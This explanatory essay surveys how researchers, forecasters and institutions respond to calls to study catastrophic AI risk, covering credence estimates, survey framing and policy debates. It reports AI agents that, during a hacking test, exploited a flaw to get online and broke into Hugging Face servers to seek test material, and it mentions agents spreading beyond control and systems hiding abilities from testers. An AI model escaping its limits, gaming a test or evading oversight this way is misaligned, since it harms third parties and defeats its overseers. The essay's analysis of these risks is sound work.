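# Responding to calls to study low-probability catastrophic risks from advanced AI

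## The risk in question, and how likely people say it is

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will harm a large part of humanity or its institutions. Existential risk is the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. For years, some researchers, company employees and officials have called for these dangers to be studied, and responses have ranged from agreement to laughter. A call for study is different from a request to restrict or halt AI, although the same people often make both.

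Much of the worry concerns loss of control over systems more capable than the people running them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities past anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described what loss of control might look like, with agents earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks with no human in charge. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) sets Ball's description beside a real incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and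 compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards.

People also worry about misuse, which doesn't require an AI system to act on its own. A person or a state could use one to make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, and millions could die. Either misuse or loss of control might lead to extinction, but neither has to. Loss of control could leave most people alive but powerless, and an engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions without ending civilisation. Forecasters and survey designers group these outcomes differently, so two people quoting "the risk from AI" may mean different things.

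The meaning of "advanced AI" has also changed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes frontier systems that can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods. Conitzer argues that these abilities make recursive self-improvement plausible, meaning that an AI system designs a better one, which then designs an even better one. AI companies are now starting to pursue what was until recently an abstract idea. So in late 2026 the phrase covers today's best models and whatever they may help to build. People answered the older surveys when AI systems were much weaker.

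### Credence and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. When a researcher gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, the 5% is a credence, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. People in the field call their own credence in extinction or a comparable disaster their p(doom).

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and it lets us compare dangers that differ in both. If someone thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of everyone alive, the expected loss is 0.01 × 800 million, or 8 million lives. That person thinks there will most likely be no deaths, and otherwise 800 million, so the 8 million is not a prediction of how many will die.

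In everyday speech, "unlikely" can describe anything from a bad hand at cards to something that will never happen in the lifetime of the universe. A combination lock with ten digits on each wheel helps illustrate this range. For each probability, the table shows how many wheels the lock would need for a single blind guess to have that chance of opening it, and how using that probability changes the result of the sum above.

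| Credence | Wheels on the lock | Expected loss, for a harm of 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 80 million lives |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 8 million lives |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 800 lives |
| 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 20 | less than a billionth of one life |

People plan around a one-in-ten chance. A surgeon would mention a one-in-a-hundred risk of death before an operation, and many patients would hesitate. One in a million is about the chance of tossing twenty heads in a row, and few people change their plans because of it. Someone who had tried one combination on the twenty-wheel lock every second since the Big Bang would have tried less than half of one per cent of them. None of the probabilities that follow is nearly as low as the one in that last row.

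### What forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated various risks to humanity. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with money offered for success, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that reports these figures, rejects such numbers as a basis for policy but still rates the tournament as the best exercise of its kind.

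The organisers defined extinction as a world with fewer than 5,000 people left. They also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which includes disasters that most people would survive. For this broader category, the medians for 2100 rose to 12% among the experts and a little over 2% among the superforecasters, more than five times their median for extinction.

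The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a different panel in May and June 2026, this time asking for separate probabilities under slow and rapid AI progress. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 as 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that by 2030 AI is still a capable assistant to human workers. "Rapid" means that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%. A good part of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress, since someone who expects AI to stall can give a low probability without thinking very capable AI is safe.

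In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger these experts see this century. Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they are more worried than experts about this kind of event.

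In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of those risks, they judged a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 to be more than 10% likely if business went on as usual. But an outcome could count as catastrophic while falling well short of harm to a large part of humanity. The examples given were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough year of cyberattacks could cause such losses without killing anyone.

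### What AI researchers say

The best-known survey of the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues responded, 15% of the roughly 20,000 contacted. The team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people already worried about AI would not be overrepresented. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three wordings of the main question, which are listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another named human inability to control AI systems as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Depending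 on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

The average was higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. For the plain wording, the average was 16.2%. A newspaper can accurately quote either the average or the median.

The team ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The top of the 2023 range was 51%. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to have more priority. For a call for study, this support may matter more than the risk estimates, because it is broad even though researchers disagree widely about the odds.

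These results combine extinction with the alternative "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to extinction alone, and that there is some evidence the share is low. So "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" is a common kind of misquotation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the complaint that the framing inflates the danger.

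The format in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the outcome they are asked about. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the extinction risk as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. The rounding argument seems right for the median, but it leaves open what people mean when they type "1%".

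Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. They answered before the event began, and their question was nearly the same as the one the researchers were asked. The AI Impacts respondents differed from that audience. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

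One large survey seems to suggest less concern about existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in mid-2024, from researchers who had published AI papers. They deliberately avoided probabilities and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to act on human values and keeping them under human direction. Malicious use came first with 11%, and misinformation and jobs were also well ahead of existential risk.

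The two results are compatible. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3% figure measures priorities, and it is evidence against the idea that the profession is preoccupied with doom. It doesn't show that researchers think the probability of extinction is negligible, because nobody asked them to estimate it. The sample behind the 3% figure is also weaker in one respect, since the analysed responses come from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023.

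In a more recent survey, reported by Sandle in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result measures a policy preference, not how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone could hold that preference because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but see little benefit in developing AI quickly.

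### Individual estimates, and whether "low" is the word

Some of the highest figures come from people who work on the problem. On 9 September 2026 the press reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Hubinger spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years, yet it is more than three times what the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave for the whole period to 2100.

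Several other researchers who have spoken publicly share Hubinger's concern. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit for alignment research, now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance of extinction, without specifying a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or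 coordinated slowdown first.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI that range from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that people on such lists define "doom" differently, with some meaning extinction and others permanent disempowerment. People who volunteer a figure to a journalist are not a random sample of any group.

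The label "low-probability" is disputed. It fits LeCun's estimate and arguably the superforecasters' 0.38%, but not Hubinger's or Nanda's, and many of those who ask for study would reject it. Most of them are therefore not arguing that the chance is tiny but the stakes are enormous, so rebutting that argument does not refute their case. Even when "low" is accurate, it can mislead. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of some 30 million lives, though whether a figure like 0.38% is reliable enough for this calculation is a separate dispute.

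People respond to calls for study in several ways. Some agree, as did the experts and public figures who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some grant that the risk may be real but want to wait until the technology is closer or until rivals act too. The Trump administration's "We can't pause", which Axios quotes with the explanation that China won't, partly fits here, although it answers a request to slow down, not a call for study. Others ask for evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with an imagined forecast that aliens will land within ten years, which no sensible person would accept without seeing the grounds for it. Others prefer to focus on different risks. O'Donovan and colleagues urge policymakers and researchers to work on risks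 that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Some deny the danger outright, as LeCun comes close to doing, or deny that the warnings are sincere and attribute them to marketing or a wish for rules that shut out competitors. And some ridicule the subject, usually by comparing it to science fiction; one researcher in O'Donovan's survey complained of people who treat AI as an evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

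## Saying a risk needs study and saying it will happen

In some of these responses, the critic answers a prediction when someone has only asked for an investigation. It helps to sort claims about a catastrophe by strength and, separately, requests by cost.

### Two ladders

Claims about a catastrophe range from possible, to credible, to likely, to near-certain. To show that a catastrophe is possible, one only needs a coherent account of it that breaks no known law of nature. An alien landing is possible in this sense, so possibility alone is a poor reason to spend money. A catastrophe is credible if there is some evidence for it, for example that people are building the thing that would cause it, or that smaller accidents of the same kind have already happened. A likely catastrophe is one that will probably happen, and showing this takes evidence that the obvious defences will fail. Near-certainty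 is harder still to justify, because one has to rule out every way things could go well, such as AI progress stalling, safety research succeeding or governments stepping in.

By this standard Hubinger's 10% makes extinction credible but not likely. Williams's 70% makes it likely.

Requests about a possible catastrophic risk from advanced AI range from studying it, to taking cheap precautions, to imposing restrictions, to halting development.

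| Request | For a cracked wall | For advanced AI | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Pay a surveyor | Fund research on whether AI systems hide abilities from testers | A credible danger, and findings that could change what someone does |
| Cheap precautions | Prop up the wall | Require companies to report serious incidents | Some idea of how the harm would come about |
| Restrictions | Close off the room | Limit how capable a system companies may train | Evidence that the danger outweighs the lost benefits, and that the limit would reduce it |
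| Halt | Move the family out | Stop frontier development everywhere | A danger grave enough to give up the technology for, and evidence that lesser measures would fail |

A homeowner can pay a surveyor without believing that the house will fall down. If the surveyor finds nothing, the owner has lost only a fee, which is far less than a family loses by moving out for no reason. Similarly, unnecessary research on AI wastes some salaries and computing time, while an unnecessary halt could delay medical treatments for years. A merely credible danger can therefore justify research even when it can't justify a halt. Deciding exactly when research is worth funding requires a separate calculation.

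We can't work out how likely people think a catastrophe is from the policies they ask for, or the other way round. Someone who thinks extinction is only 2% likely may want restrictions because the harm would be so great, while someone who thinks it near-certain may see no point in a national halt that other countries would ignore.

### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell looks for the weakest claim that would still justify doing something. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets out what Chappell calls an "ultra-minimal argument", aimed at people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, and has four premises:

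1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could gradually lose power over its future.
4. Credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction warrant urgent investigation and spending on precautions. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as credible.

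Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants both investigation and precautionary measures, but leaves open what form these should take. Someone who accepts the argument is committed to studying the risk, but not to any particular precaution.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, which is higher than the chance that it kills everyone. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving it. Their estimate of the extinction risk from it is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Under Chappell's test, this risk would still be credible, unless a 90% chance is enough to be confident of survival.

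The premise about timing drew the most detailed objections. One commenter argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it, and that today's language models don't provide that evidence because they can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. The commenter also argued that most of the ideas behind recent progress are old, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 design on which language models run. The commenter cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843, a hundred years before the first general-purpose digital computer, against "exaggerated ideas" of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do.

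Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress, when some experts think it could come soon, than in a decade picked at random. Lovelace could have thought continued rapid progress was more likely than usual and still been about 99% sure that the field would soon hit a hurdle. Chappell says that claiming something will happen and claiming there is at least a 1% chance of it are "very different claims". Lovelace's caution was justified, so a 1% credence in continued rapid progress would have been too.

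Chappell has the stronger argument. To reject the premise, one has to be more than 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive in time, and doubts about current methods don't justify that much confidence. Those doubts are also harder to maintain now. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" in a letter published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026). Such models aren't superintelligent, but their abilities would be surprising if current methods were a dead end.

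Another commenter objected to leaving room for a view because intelligent people hold it. The commenter asked whether we should also give Hinduism a probability above 1%, since many more professors believe in it than in near-term human-level AI. The reply was that human-level AI violates no known law of physics and that some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build it. These reasons support the premise better than a count of believers does.

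One could also doubt that superintelligence would threaten survival, but the lifespans of other mammal species are weak grounds for that doubt, because no other mammal has tried to build a machine cleverer than itself. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an essay that puts the chance of doom at a few per cent, reasons from those lifespans. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction per decade, and the commenter guesses that humanity's risk is a hundred times lower.

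A critic who refutes the sudden takeover scenario still has to address gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. But the gradual scenario makes a weaker case for urgency, because people would have more time to notice that they were losing control.

The commenter who cited Lovelace also denied that a credible risk is enough to justify more work. The commenter argued that AI safety isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already study it, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The commenter said both objections would hold even if the chance were 1%. The first concerns where the next donation should go, and someone could accept it while wanting existing research to continue. The second is more serious, because research that can't discover anything isn't worth even a little money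 or effort. Chappell admitted not knowing enough about safety research to answer it. Researchers can at least study today's systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although nobody knows how much of what they learn will apply to superintelligence.

### Gowers joins a panel and declines to sign a letter

The mathematician Timothy Gowers came to support studying extinction risk from AI because he was unsure how much to worry about it. In summer 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety. He then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he accepted: "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it". Given the stakes, he wanted as many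 people as possible to think seriously about the question. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, and had avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared finding that he ought to act.

Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. A reduction of that size would remove 2% of a 5% risk, but over a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38%. So even this argument for study depends on how large the risk is and how much the research can reduce it.

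Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term, but he wants "all hands on deck". People who favor different policies can therefore work for the same institute. Joining the panel commits Gowers only to the research.

In September 2026 Gowers also declined to sign the Fields medallists' letter, but this doesn't show scepticism about AI risk, because the letter doesn't mention extinction. The signatories complain that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They fear that understanding, which they consider the primary goal of mathematics, will be neglected. They want mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues "urgently", but don't call for a halt. The "misalignment"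 in the title of Tao's post is between the goals of companies and those of mathematicians, whereas safety researchers use the word for AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. Perhaps the main reason Gowers didn't sign was that the letter described problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Some mathematicians do seek to solve problems mainly to understand, but others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Gowers is closer to the second group and didn't want to suggest that their temperament was wrong. This disagreement is about what mathematics is for, so we can't infer from it how likely Gowers thinks an AI catastrophe is.

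Another letter from mathematicians, published five days after the medallists', was about existential risk. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians in the UK's science academy had written to its president. Green argued that mathematicians can see, independently of the AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying. The signatories wanted the Royal Society to declare that speed an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Such a declaration would not restrict anything by itself, but few people would call for one if they thought more study was enough.

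### People who do predict disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the title is a fair summary of their view. They also contributed to *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger and colleagues, which states the prediction more carefully. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Bensinger and colleagues would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away. They call for an "aggressive policy response", which is in proportion to their prediction. Even they don't say that extinction is inevitable, since they think such a response could still avert it.

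A prediction this strong depends on every step of the argument. Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal. A critic who thinks each step is only 50% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of extinction, if someone builds superintelligence, at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. That is far too low to justify predicting that "everyone dies", but it is more than enough for Chappell's argument, so the critic can reject the prediction and still have good reason to support study.

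*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which reviews the year after the book came out, says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably control the systems they already have. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because that also depends on what it would want and whether anyone could stop it.

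### One survey and two headlines

People have confused studying a risk with predicting it for at least ten years. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research to test the warnings in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", so the fellows were not asked whether the risks needed study. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

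Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He combined the last two groups and reported that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Part of the case for a distant date was that AI programs of the time couldn't score above 60% on eighth-grade science tests.

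Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was counted among those who weren't worried. They noted that if the 67.5% were added to the 7.5% instead, the headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The largest group of respondents expected superintelligence, but not soon, so either side could cite them as support. Neither headline shows how dangerous they thought it would be.

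Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers as evidence of the danger. More than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. This result does address the danger, but it combines extinction with much milder harm. The two sides were also closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Etzioni had listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the "valid concerns" about AI, while Bostrom had written that his book's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

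The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still argued that research should start right away, because preparing for smarter-than-human AI would probably take several decades. In a survey of researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 48% thought society should give research on AI's risks more priority, and 12% thought it should give it less.

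### How each side changes the subject

Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) nevertheless calls the 10% figure a "prediction" and discusses its accuracy alongside the "doomsday scenario". LaBossiere was also responding to Jacob Coxon, who had warned of a "strong chance" that everyone could die soon unless development slows. Coxon's statement is much closer to a prophecy and can fairly be answered as one, but that answer doesn't refute someone who said 10%. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the views that reached the wider public after Coxon's resignation were among the most extreme, although even these were "moderate probabilities of mass extinction".

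A critic can also argue for a conclusion that the other side already accepts. In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) describes Pinker as offering reasons "why AI might not be so dangerous after all". Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster already agrees that AI might not be so dangerous. To show that study is unnecessary, a critic would have to argue that AI almost certainly isn't dangerous, or that study wouldn't help.

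Some critics object even to asking about extinction risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should ask. Van Erven's complaint about the mechanism is fair, since leaving it out makes the answers harder to interpret. But a researcher who asks people for a probability hasn't claimed that it is high.

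Advocates can make the opposite mistake by winning agreement that a risk deserves study and then treating that agreement as support for a halt. *The Problem* opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and stressing how many senior researchers endorsed it, then moves on to expected extinction and aggressive policy. The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but not that extinction was the expected outcome, or to any particular policy. Bensinger and colleagues mark the prediction as their own with "We believe", but a hurried reader could easily credit it to the signatories as well.

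The need for study can be an honest argument for a halt. If research needs several decades, as the World Economic Forum's writers thought, and superintelligence could arrive in a year or two, as Bensinger and colleagues won't rule out, the research may finish too late. In that case, even someone who finds the danger merely credible has some reason to want more time. But supporters of study needn't accept these claims about speed, so advocates of a halt have to defend them separately.

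### What a quiet decade shows

A commenter on Chappell's essay complained that giving catastrophe, say, a 1% chance within ten years is an unfalsifiable claim. Even if the decade goes exactly as someone with a credence of 0.002% would expect, people who said 2%, 20% or even 60% could still think they had been right.

We can check this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a credence on new evidence. Suppose we start with equal credence in the sceptic's 0.002% per decade and in one of the higher figures. The table shows how much credence we should still give the higher figure after several decades without a catastrophe, if the risk stays the same each decade.

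| Claimed risk per decade | After one quiet decade | After ten quiet decades |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 47.5% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 28.6% | 0.01% |

The commenter is right about 2% and mostly right about 20%, but wrong about 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would count seriously against anyone who had said 60%. Even a century without one would barely count against the 1% claim, and wouldn't count in its favor, because both sides expected nothing to happen. A decade without a catastrophe would hardly test Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction unless someone built superintelligence during it, since they only predict what happens if someone does.

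Waiting is therefore a poor way to settle the matter, but other evidence can arrive sooner. Etzioni later proposed some warning signs that human-level AI is close, listed in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. These are signs of capability, and a capable system could still be safe. Evidence of danger would have to come from how AI systems behave, for instance whether they evade the controls that people put on them. Suppose such an evasion is 10% more probable if the 1% claim is true than if the sceptic is right. Seeing one should then shift our odds toward the 1% claim about ten times as far as a quiet decade would shift them toward the sceptic's view.

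## How scientific bodies and governments have answered

An institution can respond to a call for study by commissioning research, testing AI systems, or setting rules. Commissioning research only requires officials to think the question is worth asking. Testing requires technical staff and access to models that companies may not have released yet. Setting rules requires the most agreement, because rules bind companies that may not share the concern. Scientific bodies and governments have responded in these ways since 2008, and more than once they have had to return to something they had postponed.

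### A sceptical panel that still wanted research

In 2008 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

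Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panel's members about an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) and about large-scale loss of control. But the members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and to find out how likely one is.

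Their stated grounds for doubt were thin. Horvitz and Selman say that AI scientists found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing" and contrast this with the fast-moving biology of 1975, but they don't explain why a slow field couldn't speed up. The group that looked at loss of control also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", while some of its members were asking for the research that would show how low it was. Experts can reasonably give an estimate before the research is done, but they should present it as a guess.

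The panel handled misuse better. Its members imagined malware that would learn about people and organisations and then act against them in secret. They knew of no such attacks but still recommended working on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist. Five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

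Horvitz and Selman then joined the three founders of DeepMind and others in writing a public call for research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). They called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely", and pointed to "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". Because they asked for research rather than restrictions, people who disagreed about the danger could easily sign the letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists Horvitz and the president of AAAI beside Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter, now counts more than 11,000 signatures.

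A private donor responded fastest. The letter came out on 11 January 2015, and four days later Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced $10 million in grants for the research it called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Two verdicts from 2016

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study of that name to the AAAI panel's 2009 discussions. Stanford University hosts the study, whose standing committee appoints a panel of experts every five years. The first panel had 17 members, at least two of whom had also served on the AAAI panel. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

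That finding came from a narrow study. The committee had asked how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030, excluding military uses. The panel concentrated on eight areas of city life, such as transport, healthcare and entertainment. This brief was poorly suited to finding out whether humanity could lose control of its future, and the word "imminent" limits the finding further. But the panel also wrote that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible", a claim that a study of city life could hardly support.

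The panel offered reassurance on the grounds that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to soon. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a system can escape its limits without such goals. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) explains how it happened in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had relaxed their safety restrictions but denied them direct internet access. Trying to pass the test, the models exploited a flaw to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for that material.

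The panel did recommend more research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society. It also warned that approaching AI mainly with fear might drive development underground and impede work on safety.

The White House consulted more widely. In June 2016 its science office asked the public for information about AI, and 161 responses came in. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), compiled by a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, reproduces parts of those that discuss safety. Bostrom proposed four problems for immediate research:

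- how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce
- how to make sure people can interrupt it
- how to stop it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways
- how to teach it what its users value

AAAI called safety research urgent in its response, but added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that officials should avoid alarming language in the absence of "any quantifiable risk".

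The government answered in October with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council accepted the call for study and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI, which had sent in a submission, called the result "very promising".

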